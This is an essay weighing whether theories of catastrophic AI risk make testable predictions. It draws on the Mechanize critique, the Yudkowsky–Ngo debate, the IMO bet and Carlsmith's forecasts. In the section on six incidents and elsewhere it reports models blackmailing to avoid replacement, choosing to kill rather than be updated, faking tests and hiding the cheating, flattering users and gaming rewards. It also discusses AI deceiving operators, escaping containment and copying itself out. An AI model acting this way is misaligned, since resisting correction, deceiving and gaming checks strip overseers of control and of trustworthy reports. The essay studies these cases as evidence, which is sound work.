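In Barnett's reconstruction of MIRI's story, a single AI has its own long-term values, improves itself very quickly until almost nothing can stop it, turns out to care about nothing its developers tried to teach it, and kills everyone. Most of this describes how AI systems develop and respond to training, so it would be odd if it implied nothing about earlier systems. One participant in the discussion gave the example of an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the earth. The astronomer may not know the asteroid's colour, but can say where it will appear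 in the sky on the nights before impact. Yudkowsky answers that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them, which Barnett called a cop-out.

Another participant used conservation of expected evidence to criticise MIRI, whose researchers seemed to have become more confident over the years. If observations made them more confident, those observations were more probable under their theory than under its rivals, and the researchers should be able to name other observations that would have made them less confident. If the theory implies nothing about present systems, the behaviour of those systems can't have justified any change in confidence.

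This is a good argument, but it implies that there was possible counter-evidence to the theory, which undercuts the charge that the theory is literally unfalsifiable. It also overlooks that somebody can reasonably become more worried because companies are moving faster or governments are doing less than expected, and neither tests a claim about what training does to an AI's values.

### The Mechanize essay

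Barnett developed the complaint in November 2025 with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The three have a stake in the answer because they co-founded Mechanize, an AI company. They write that critics say the company's work will destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues concede that demanding direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence would be unreasonable. They ask instead for a theory of current training methods that is supported by evidence and implies the prediction about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that methods like today's produce alien preferences, and companies have trained many models with today's methods, so there should be plenty to examine. But by the critics' count, the chapter that makes this argument spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens watching the earth and over 1,400 on a fictional company training a fictional AI called Mink. The critics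 find almost no research on real models in the chapter.

The concession makes the complaint harder to dismiss. The critics would accept evidence short of a catastrophe. They want a model of existing systems that could turn out wrong, as Hamilton's model of insect sex ratios could have.

The critics also address the claim that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of an AI's motives, because many possible goals could lead an AI to act friendly, and most of those goals would turn out badly if a powerful system pursued them. They compare this to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, including a plot to poison everyone, and one could even claim that most possible goals involving cookies are not generous. The critics argue that the poisoning hypothesis is still implausible without specific evidence of murderous intent.

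A coworker who brings cookies to the office could be generous or could be a poisoner. Both explanations predict the cookies, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and seeing the cookies barely changes the odds. People eat them because almost nobody poisons an office. The critics are right that a goal doesn't become probable just because it fits the behaviour, and that counting possible goals can't replace evidence about which ones training produces. However, the two sides disagree about the starting odds for AI. We have long experience of human colleagues but not of advanced AI, and nobody trained the coworker repeatedly to bring cookies. A suspicious colleague could also have a cookie tested in a laboratory, which would help distinguish the two explanations. So the analogy supports the demand for positive evidence of hidden malice, but it doesn't show that no evidence could reveal whether the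 malice exists.

Barnett and colleagues also think the theory would most naturally predict that people sometimes catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. S.K., a commenter on the essay, replies that no known model could live independently of humans or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing. This auxiliary assumption is reasonable, but S.K. gives no measurable level of capability above which the absence of such plots would count against the theory.

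The essay's last charge of this kind concerns Yudkowsky and Soares's track record. They were writing about AI long before language models, but according to the critics they predicted neither the models nor how easily developers would get capable ones to behave in a friendly way. Each time new evidence seemed to challenge their views, they said their theory had been compatible with it all along. The critics say it makes no difference whether they reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were always too vague to be disproved, because either way the theory only explains data after the fact.

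It makes some difference whether a claim was reinterpreted later or was vague from the start. Readers can check a reinterpretation against the earlier text. If the claim was always vague, nothing has refuted it, but its supporters can't count its consistency with the evidence in its favor.

### Six incidents

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence from real models, though mostly outside the book. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list six cases:

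- An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, engaged in blackmail, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- Nine out of ten models, from several companies, showed a willingness to kill a human rather than undergo an update, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
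- Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, talked like a Nazi and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users, after an update.
- Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They say these cases look just like what the "alien drives" theory predicts, and quite unlike what one would expect if making AIs nice were easy.

Barnett and colleagues quote only the headings of this list, and the original text is more careful in places. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the nine models showed "or at least acted out" a willingness to kill. They also report Anthropic's statement that the final Claude Opus 4 behaved roughly like other deployed models, with a note that its extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit but still more common than in earlier models. Some of their other notes weaken the list. Their heading describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as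 cheating "regularly", but the passage they quote from Anthropic's report uses the word "occasionally". In one of the delusion cases, a cult formed around a chatbot instructed to blur the line between reality and fiction, so its behaviour was roughly what someone had requested.

The critics' main reply is that all six behaviours are distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. The critics conclude that a "human drives" theory fits the list better than an alien one. They add that the behaviours are rare, just as wild antisemitism is rare among people.

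Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "alien." By alien drives, Yudkowsky and Soares mean, roughly, weird and complicated drives toward ends that nobody intended, which match helpfulness in ordinary conditions but diverge from it in unusual ones. Barnett and colleagues take "alien" to mean unlike a human. Grok's outburst was presumably unintended but also very human, so it is an example of alien drives in the first sense and a counterexample in the second.

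### Which theory expected what

A fair test asks how probable each theory made an incident before it happened.

Human drives made the Nazi content of Grok's outburst more likely, because a system that learned from human writing has read a great deal about Nazis, and a drive picked at random from all possible drives would hardly have produced such content. S.K. gives the instruction that allegedly set off the outburst, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. S.K. says almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler. That such a mild instruction was enough counts somewhat against the theory that models respond as people would.

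The blackmail does little to favor either theory, because a person facing replacement might resort to it, and so might a system with strange goals that needed to survive to pursue them. Killing to avoid an update is less typical of people, so the fact that nine models out of ten did it is some evidence against a theory of ordinary human drives. But that figure counts models rather than attempts, and a model playing a part in an obviously dramatic scenario might do the same under any theory.

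Cheating by AI systems isn't evidence for any one theory of AI risk, because specialists of every persuasion would have predicted it. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay argued that MIRI deserves no special credit for foreseeing such failures, and cited a 1998 paper, older than MIRI, on a simulated cyclist. The programmers rewarded the cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius and kept collecting the reward.

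Users like praise, so a company that trains a model on users' approval will probably get some flattery, whether one calls the resulting drive human or alien.

Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the cases of users who lost touch with reality. Chatbots feed people's delusions even though, if asked, they will agree that doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares call this early evidence that an AI which knows what friendliness is won't necessarily act on it. That seems right, but it doesn't point to anything alien, since people also do things they know to be harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a more ordinary possibility, that six hours into a conversation the model in some sense fails to use what it knows, and they admit that they can only speculate.

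Suppose that, before any of this happened, the chance of such a list by 2025 was 80 per cent if the alien theory was true, 80 per cent if the human theory was true, and 20 per cent if AIs were easy to make nice. The list would then favour the alien theory over easy niceness by 4 to 1, but it wouldn't help us choose between the alien and human theories. I invented these numbers, but I think anyone who estimated them honestly would get a similar pattern.

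!!!

With the same numbers, a clean record would have favoured easy niceness by 4 to 1, and anyone who counts the list as support has to accept that too. Yudkowsky and Soares partly do, because they say to look at how an AI behaves in strange, high-pressure situations. But some Claude models have resisted attempts to make them harmful, which looks like good behaviour under pressure. In *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, another part of the supplement, they answer that this isn't strong evidence either, since many brittle stand-ins for harmlessness would produce the same resistance. They may be right, but if bad behaviour under pressure supports the theory and good behaviour under pressure hardly counts against it, they should describe what good behaviour would count strongly against it.

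### What a theory of human drives would forbid

The critics' own theory needs the same scrutiny. Hitler and the people who hid others from him were all human, so if "human" covers everything people have done, a model could do almost anything without contradicting the theory. Popper made much the same complaint about Adler's theory.

At first, some observations seem to count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention conversations between language models that turn into strange gibberish, and a Claude model that kept walling players of the game Minecraft into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them. The critics don't discuss these cases. S.K. adds GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit. A determined defender could reply that this behavior is less odd than some cults people have founded.

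The theory becomes testable once it predicts how often a behaviour occurs. Barnett and colleagues come close when they compare the share of antisemitic chatbots with the share of antisemitic people. Researchers could give human volunteers the same role, instructions and threats that the models received, and count how many choose blackmail. If models chose it ten times as often, that would count strongly against a theory of ordinary human drives. Researchers could also remove stories about murderous computers from a model's training text. If the model learned its behaviour from such stories, blackmail should become rarer. If the behaviour came from strange goals formed later in training, it should change much less.

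The essay also contains a bolder claim, that "you do get what you train for". Natural selection can only shape a brain through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. The critics therefore expect a close and predictable link between training data and behaviour. They compare a child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest, who will very probably come to condemn it too. (A commenter on the forum objected that developers adjust the network only through a simple scoring rule and a standard update procedure, which would easily fit into DNA, so their control is cruder than it sounds.)

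This claim rules out many outcomes, and ChatGPT's flattery may already be a counterexample. S.K. notes that the flattery violated OpenAI's published rules for its models. The flattery is a counterexample if "what you train for" means what the developers intended, but probably not if it means what the training rewarded. On the second reading, however, the claim is compatible with developers failing to get what they want, which is a large part of what worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

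Evidence that AIs lack alien drives wouldn't prove them safe. S.K. says that if AIs do have human drives, aligning them could be as hard as it would have been to keep the Germans from embracing Nazism. A participant in the forum discussion called the question of alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous. Another replied that this is a different argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's, and that anyone who makes it instead has stopped defending theirs. I think this reply is correct. If AIs turned out not to have alien drives, the book's theory would have failed, even though the danger might still be real.

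### Whether MIRI changed its prediction

The best-documented dispute about reinterpretation began in 2023, when Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. People often summarise it as a quarrel over whether MIRI once predicted that AI would fail to understand human values. Barnett's claim was narrower than that, and three different achievements are easy to confuse here:

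- An AI understands what people value.
- An AI tells people, reliably and on request, how good or bad an outcome would be, so that they could use its answers as a specification of human values.
- An AI acts on those values because it cares about them.

Barnett argued that MIRI's writers should have become more optimistic, because they had treated specifying human values as a major part of the problem and OpenAI's GPT-4 could already judge everyday outcomes about as well as most people. He said he wasn't accusing MIRI of having denied that AI would understand human values. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been talking about getting values into an AI's preferences, which is a different task from getting them into its picture of the world.

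The older texts offer some support to both sides. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device that grants wishes by resetting time until the wish comes true. A man asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building and throws her clear. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The device isn't an AI and understands nothing, so the essay makes no prediction about what AIs will understand, and he later added a note saying so. But a reader could easily conclude from it that someone would have to write down all of morality, and that this would be very hard.

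Soares gave the same impression in a talk that MIRI published in 2017. He used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop, and he said that much of the difficulty lies in stating the right objective.

Other texts support MIRI's side. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who also worked there, published *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, an essay whose title is more or less its thesis. Soares warns in the abstract of his paper *The Value Learning Problem*, also from before GPT-4, that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".

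MIRI drew the distinction between knowing and caring before language models turned out to be good at ethics questions, so the charge of reinterpretation fails on that point. Barnett's claim about emphasis holds up better. If developers had to write out an entire morality by hand, they would have two hard problems, stating the goal and getting an AI to adopt it. GPT-4 made the first look considerably easier. That should have lowered MIRI's estimate of the total difficulty at least a little, unless its writers never thought the first problem contributed much.

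None of these texts specifies when, or at what level of ability, an AI would be able to give acceptable answers about human values, so GPT-4's answers couldn't contradict them. The critics are right that MIRI gets no credit for evidence it accommodated but didn't predict. However, although these texts didn't predict that chatbots would be friendly, they didn't predict that chatbots would be unfriendly either.

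### Andreessen's broader charge

While Barnett and his co-authors criticise one theory, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, criticises the whole idea that AI might destroy humanity. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how we would know we were entering a danger zone, and complains that the only answer he gets is that nobody can prove the catastrophe won't happen.

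*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs Andreessen's reasoning from an appearance on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two language models extracted speakers' premises and conclusions from summaries of the episodes, and a third combined the results. In this reconstruction, Andreessen holds that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses and predictive models, which makes them closer to religion than science. He also considers them contradictory, because the AI they describe is clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.

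The two complaints support each other, since a contradiction implies everything, and a theory that implies everything rules out nothing. But there is no contradiction, because an AI could understand that its developers had made a mistake and still have no motive to correct it. The complaint about testability is too broad. Researchers can already check some of Carlsmith's six premises, such as the claim that there are strong incentives to build and deploy highly capable AI systems that make plans.

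Koçak and colleagues contrast Andreessen with Yudkowsky, who on the same podcast describes the critical moment as the point at which a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get past security measures. In their models, this is a testable scenario that answers Andreessen. I think it answers him only in part, because researchers can test whether a system has these abilities, but an AI that had them and never used them for its own ends would be evidence against Yudkowsky's theory only if he had said it would use them that way.

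This pair is also unusual. Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of optimists and pessimists about existential risk. They traced about 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements to claims about causes, 26 per cent to forecasts and only 19 per cent to claims about present or past facts. Evidence can in principle narrow disagreements about causes and forecasts, provided that each side says in advance what it expects to see.

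One participant in the forum discussion rejected the demand for evidence, writing that many arguments about AI risk are logical and concern behaviour that may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter argued that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is enough reason to worry that a smarter AI might find it too. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss it as contrived.

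A valid argument makes its conclusion at least as probable as all its premises taken together, but the premises here include claims about what gradient descent tends to produce, which logic can't establish. The commenter's example shows that deception is possible. Barnett had already agreed in 2024 that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He was objecting to a probability above 80 per cent, which needs much stronger support than a demonstration of possibility.

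## The case that the theories do make predictions

Some defenders deny that a theory of AI risk has to predict what happens before the catastrophe. Some of them argue that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course. Others argue that the critics' view is no better tested, or that a deep enough principle can be trusted because it already explains familiar facts. There is also a small record of forecasts, though most are about how fast AI will improve rather than how it will behave.

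### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky's claim that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, which Barnett called a cop-out, is true of many things. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. Chemists often know which substances a reaction will end with, even when the short-lived intermediate ones are almost impossible to observe. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

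These predictions are trustworthy because each rests on a tested theory, which usually predicts intermediate points as well. The chance that the atom survives t minutes is 2⁻ᵗ. The formula that gives the figure for an hour also predicts that about 125 out of a thousand such atoms will be left after three minutes, so physicists would soon find out if it were wrong.

Critics in the online debate also argued, by analogy with the asteroid and other forecasts, that a theory of what superintelligence will do should imply something about weaker systems. A climate scientist can't say whether it will rain on a particular day in 2100, but a forecast of the climate in 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. The point applies to scale as well as time. Anyone who can explain how a nuclear war would kill billions of people can also explain how one bomb would kill many.

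In chemistry, we also know why the path doesn't matter. The final mixture depends on the difference in free energy (roughly, the energy available to do work) between the starting materials and the products. A catalyst gives the reaction a faster route without changing the final mixture. One critic replied that he had seen no comparable argument that AI development has an equilibrium that hardly depends on how people pursue it, and showing that everyone is dead in that equilibrium would take still more evidence. Even a well-understood endpoint may be a long way off. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

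The chess example also depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. The same critic asked whether humans and AI would be playing a zero-sum game, why all humans should count as one player and all AIs as another, whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning would mean killing everyone or only getting more resources. In chess, the rules settle these questions, and we can estimate a program's strength from its past games. The standard rating formula gives a player rated d points higher an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 99 per cent for a lead of 800 points. We have no such rating for a superintelligence and no agreed rules for a game between it and humans.

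A defender offered Leonardo da Vinci as another example. Leonardo expected people to fly because birds do, and he was right, although his flapping-wing designs were wrong. This is a good argument that we can sometimes know something is possible without knowing how it will happen. But human flight took about four more centuries, and no one could have used Leonardo's reasoning to estimate its probability in a given century.

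Whether the endpoint is predictable for AI depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover every year. The chance of getting through fifty years is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, so a takeover in that time is almost certain even though its year is unknown. But if people learn from each year's failures and the risk halves annually, the chance of never having a takeover is about 81 per cent. A pessimist who treats doom like the decay of a radioactive atom therefore assumes that the risk doesn't fall quickly, which is a claim about the path to the endpoint.

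A theory doesn't have to predict everything. In an argument about how suddenly AI will become overwhelmingly powerful, one defender of a sudden jump noted that the conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and nobody counts that against it. He thought his view likewise implied nothing about how much money today's language models would make. His opponent replied that anyone who expects a sudden jump is also predicting that weaker systems won't transform the world first. The reply seems right, because a theory can leave a question open only if its conclusion doesn't depend on the answer.

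### Untested compared with what?

Another commenter who shares many of MIRI's worries rejected the charge of unfalsifiability on different grounds. He argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If both predict the same observations wherever anyone can check, which philosophers call observational equivalence, then neither can be tested against the other, and it makes no sense to criticize only one of them for this.

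His example came from a popular cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. Someone warns that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and brighter, and the dog will burn to death. The first two predictions are risky compared with the view that the fire will go out by itself, and they come true. But another observer may agree that the fire will grow and still think that the dog will survive for some reason. Nothing that happens before the end can show whether that observer or the person giving the warning is right.

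The commenter thought that people worried about AI had made plenty of predictions of the first kind. They expected very capable AI within our lifetimes when most people didn't, and they expected systems that act as unified agents when others expected mere tools or collections of separate modules. He was frustrated by critics who used to say such AI wasn't coming, then accepted that it was, but called the rest of the theory unfalsifiable.

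These successes are evidence that AI will become extremely capable, but nobody has tested whether such an AI would kill everyone. Suppose that in 2010 someone put the chance of extremely capable AI within a lifetime at 20 per cent, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 50 per cent. The overall chance of doom was 10 per cent. If progress has since persuaded this person that extremely capable AI is 90 per cent likely, the overall chance is now 45 per cent, even though the second estimate is still 50 per cent. It is reasonable for this person to be much more worried, which partly answers the complaint that MIRI's growing confidence had no basis in evidence.

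One commenter objected that falsifiability isn't symmetric, and illustrated this with three theories about the sky. The first implies that the sky is green, the second that it isn't, and the third that it could be either. The three aren't equivalent, since they make different predictions, but only the first two could turn out to be wrong. The defender answered that evidence can still favour a rival theory over the third. Seeing a blue sky, for example, would favour a theory that had predicted one.

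The two use the word "falsifiable" differently, and each is right in their own sense. The third theory has no falsifiers in Popper's sense, and it does worse than any rival that correctly predicts a colour. So the defender's argument protects a theory of AI risk only from equally vague rivals. A sceptic who says only that AI will probably turn out fine is no easier to prove wrong than the pessimist. Barnett and his co-authors are easier to prove wrong, because they expect a close and predictable link between training data and behaviour.

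The objector's other example was the pair of claims "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again". If he comes tomorrow, the second is refuted, but if he doesn't, the first survives. The defender replied that each uneventful day counts slightly against the first claim, as long as the claim implies some chance of a return that day. The same applies to a theory that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent a year. On this theory, ten quiet years have a probability of about 82 per cent, so they are only about 1.2 to 1 evidence in favour of a rival that predicted no catastrophe. If the theory rules out a catastrophe until somebody builds superintelligence, quiet years before then don't count against it.

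The fire example is persuasive partly because everyone already knows that fire is dangerous, so nobody needs a new prediction before leaving the room. A critic compared AI doom to a prophecy of divine wrath, and pointed out that people who accepted such prophecies without asking for a sign would have given away their possessions for nothing. The defender agreed that the main question was which comparison fits better. That depends on whether we have independent reasons to trust the proposed mechanism, as we do with fire.

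### Whether a deep principle needs new predictions

Yudkowsky thinks we have such reasons, and in 2021 he defended this view in a long written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Soares moderated. Much of their discussion was about consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their expected results. Both agreed that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but Ngo was less sure that the concept would describe real systems well in the years leading up to such an AI.

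Expected utility theory is the mathematical version. An agent gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the probability that an action will bring it about, and picks the action with the highest total. A 50 per cent chance of something worth 10 therefore beats a certainty of something worth 4. The usual argument for the theory is that agents who violate it can be exploited. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny each time to swap for a drink they prefer, and after three swaps will have the original drink and three pence less. Yudkowsky suggested that working through a few dozen cases like this might help someone understand the concept.

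Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky answered that people rarely make them, because simpler common-sense predictions already cover what the theory implies. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy sex. That is a real consequence of evolutionary psychology, he argued, since animals could have evolved to want to roll down hills instead, but a critic will dismiss it as too obvious to count. Ngo replied that biologists have still derived many new predictions from evolution, such as Hamilton's sex ratios, and that expected utility theory should have produced new predictions too if it is as deep as Yudkowsky thinks.

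Yudkowsky did offer one prediction about AI, which was that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to the possible paths towards them, and to divide its limited resources roughly according to the products of those weights. This is a claim about what training does, so it could be wrong. But he qualified it with "by default, usually, roughly", and he didn't say how many novel problems were enough or how to find the weights inside a network. When Ngo again asked for predictions that had already succeeded, Yudkowsky offered the prediction that people will want some things more than others.

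Yudkowsky is right that old facts can support a theory. The likelihood ratio is the same whether we learned the fact before or after somebody thought of the theory. Scientists prefer new predictions because, in practice, people who already know the answer tend to find a derivation that leads to it. Ngo said that people smarter than him or Yudkowsky had been dramatically mistaken about how well their theories fitted data they already had. Yudkowsky accepted this could happen and said he lowered his confidence accordingly. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who should still try to work out which way is north, though with less confidence than someone with a map.

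A more serious problem is that the old facts don't help us decide between the competing views. People are equally likely to have goals and act on their expectations whether future AI systems will be strong consequentialists or loose collections of habits that only sometimes involve planning. Utility theory is also flexible about what agents value. Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money out of a sense of honour, and Yudkowsky could interpret honour, too, as a way of steering towards some destination. Anyone who can choose the destination after seeing the behaviour can interpret almost any agent this way.

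Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed an essay by Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, which argues for a more gradual transition to powerful AI. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had wondered, while reading it, what detailed predictions its theories had made. His complaint was fair, because people who demand advance predictions only from the pessimists are in effect treating the optimists' theory as the default.

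One reader of the conversation gave an example of a possible new prediction from utility theory. A bacterium can often turn nutrient A into nutrient B and B back into A. Doing both at once would waste energy, so the bacterium should suppress one reaction, depending on which nutrient is scarce. More generally, at any moment, one should be able to assign a value to every substance in the cell such that the cell suppresses each reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He said he hadn't seen any data on this. If biologists found an exception, he would expect them to discover that the apparent waste served some purpose. If they found no purpose, he would count that heavily against the theory.

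This is roughly a good auxiliary assumption, because it specifies where to look next and what would count as failure. Critics could reasonably want a limit on how long the search for a hidden purpose may go on. Even complete success would be evidence about organisms that natural selection has shaped for billions of years, and someone would still have to show that gradient descent produces agents of the same kind.

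Another reader thought it was inappropriate to demand new predictions from such a theory. Once we understand why energy is conserved, he argued, we can no longer coherently imagine a universe like ours in which it isn't, and a critic should have to find a flaw in the derivation. Others replied that a principle can be impossible to refute and still not apply to a particular case. One plus one is always two, but adding a litre of alcohol to a litre of water makes slightly less than two litres of liquid. The dispute about AI is largely about whether the principle applies, since Ngo questioned whether real systems would match the abstraction.

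In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could become extremely powerful very quickly. He did not foresee that developers would first get impressive results simply by using far more computing power, and he told Ngo that the success of deep learning had changed his views a lot. He denied that it refuted his original argument, which was about what happens once an AI is capable enough, and called that argument "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter".

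Ngo replied that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will make it less relevant, and that this assumption can turn a correct argument into an incorrect one. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such assumptions out loud. The argument from consequentialism to extinction needs the same assumption. Ngo thought one surprising revolution in AI should make people less confident in it. Yudkowsky answered that it was reasonable to suspect another surprise might come, but much more questionable to expect one that brought particular benefits.

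### What would have surprised Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky once told Ngo, "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours." If so, his theory is falsifiable, and it should be possible to say what it forbids. Soares tried to do this, and understood Yudkowsky to be confident that humanity wouldn't pass slowly through a period when AI systems were well beyond shallow pattern-matching but not yet dangerous planners. Ngo's hopes rested largely on such a period, because researchers could use it to learn how to align AI. But Yudkowsky answered that his model allowed such a period, and that he would have no right to "yell at reality" if it happened.

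He later added that he had understated his confidence. He would be very pleasantly surprised if, for five years, AI systems that could dramatically raise the world's economic output existed and people used them for that. He wrote that no single principle ruled this out, but several things would have to go differently from what he expected. This is a usable prediction with a rough time limit, but by his own account its failure would count against a combination of ordinary expectations about technology and regulation, not against consequentialism.

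Yudkowsky made a more definite prediction. He did not think anyone could get an AI to make two strawberries, identical down to their cells though not their molecules, and put them on a plate without the world ending. An AI that did this safely would contradict him. Because the task sets the required capability in advance, a defender couldn't decide afterwards that the AI hadn't been powerful enough. However, he expects the first AI able to do it to be able to end the world too, so testing the prediction would be about as dangerous as building superintelligence.

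Yudkowsky's other forecasts in the conversation were less risky or had little to do with alignment. He wrote that he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, then weakened this two months later to a very tentative guess. Waymo was already selling driverless rides around Phoenix, so he must have meant commercialised on a larger scale. The company has since expanded to several other American cities. He also expected economic output to stay on its previous trend until the world ended, mainly because he thought bureaucracy held it back more than technology did. Someone who thinks AI is overrated would predict the same trend, so its continuation can't favour his view over theirs. Finally, he said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation. Companies now offer these, but their absence wouldn't have counted against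 him.

### The Olympiad bet

The best-known forecast from these debates concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about AI progress in November 2021, and in early 2022 Christiano recorded their predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 per cent chance that one could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 per cent or more.

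Both thought gold unlikely, so neither result could have embarrassed either of them much. Christiano measured the stakes in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would thus trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's after a gold medal. Christiano first suggested roughly this, then withdrew it as a recommendation because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully. One commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable.

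In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores high enough for gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where about 10 per cent of the human contestants won gold (Davies, 2025). The organisers certified DeepMind's result, but OpenAI hadn't entered the contest and did its own evaluation (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). OpenAI said its model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). DeepMind's model also kept to the time limit. A year earlier, according to Willison, DeepMind's systems had solved four of the six problems, enough for silver, but took up to three days on some of them.

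Yudkowsky and Christiano worded the deadline differently. Yudkowsky spoke of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano of an AI built before the contest. On the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped both the bet and the market would use his wording because it was more precise. Yudkowsky won the bet. A later comment on Christiano's original post reports that the market resolved to "yes" and that Christiano confirmed it.

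His victory provides less information than it seems to. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both companies' models solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and that these were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Both models failed the sixth, which was much harder than anything an AI had solved. So Christiano's forecast did better on the hardest problem, where he had been more confident.

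Christiano had also written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and his probability of a very sudden transition from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent. He described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said that it revealed little about deep facts of intelligence. The result is some reason for concern, because a sudden transition would leave less time to correct misaligned systems. But an AI with alien preferences and an AI that wanted just what its developers intended would be equally likely to win gold, so the result doesn't favour either theory over the other.

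Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for a better bet. Christiano wanted to bet on something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make a really surprising prediction, but they found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky named three developments he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: moderately good programmers earning 10 million dollars a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and somebody spending 10 trillion dollars to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but it was unclear how Yudkowsky could ever collect, since he would be certain of winning only when the world was too close to ending for four more years of growth. Christiano added that worldviews are usually "modestly undermined" rather than falsified.

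### Forecasts about misbehaviour

Carlsmith's 2021 report contains a forecast of misaligned behaviour, with a date and a threshold. His fourth premise is that some deployed systems will seek power in ways their developers didn't intend and cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. He gave the first four premises conditional probabilities of 65, 80, 40 and 65 per cent, which multiply to about a 14 per cent chance of such an event by 2070.

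If the event happens, it will be strong evidence against anyone who called it practically impossible. If it doesn't, that will be only weak evidence against Carlsmith's forecast, since he thought this outcome more likely. After half a century of waiting, the result would favour a forecast of 1 per cent over his by 0.99/0.86, or about 1.15 to 1. His caution is reasonable, but it means his forecast can't do much to settle the argument. The evidence could count most heavily against people who put the chance of extinction above 80 per cent, because they should also be able to give high probabilities to something observable before then.

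A bet on misbehaviour would be more informative than the Olympiad bet if the two sides' probabilities were further apart. Suppose a pessimist gives a 60 per cent chance, and a sceptic 10 per cent, that by the end of 2028 at least two companies will report a deployed model copying itself to an outside server without instructions to do so. If two companies do report this, the pessimist gains log₂(0.6/0.1), or 2.6 bits. If not, the sceptic gains log₂(0.9/0.4), or 1.2 bits, about nine times what Christiano would have gained if no AI had won gold. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as copying and on how to treat models that had been told to preserve themselves. They would also need some assurance that companies would report such incidents, since otherwise the sceptic could win because incidents went undetected or unreported.

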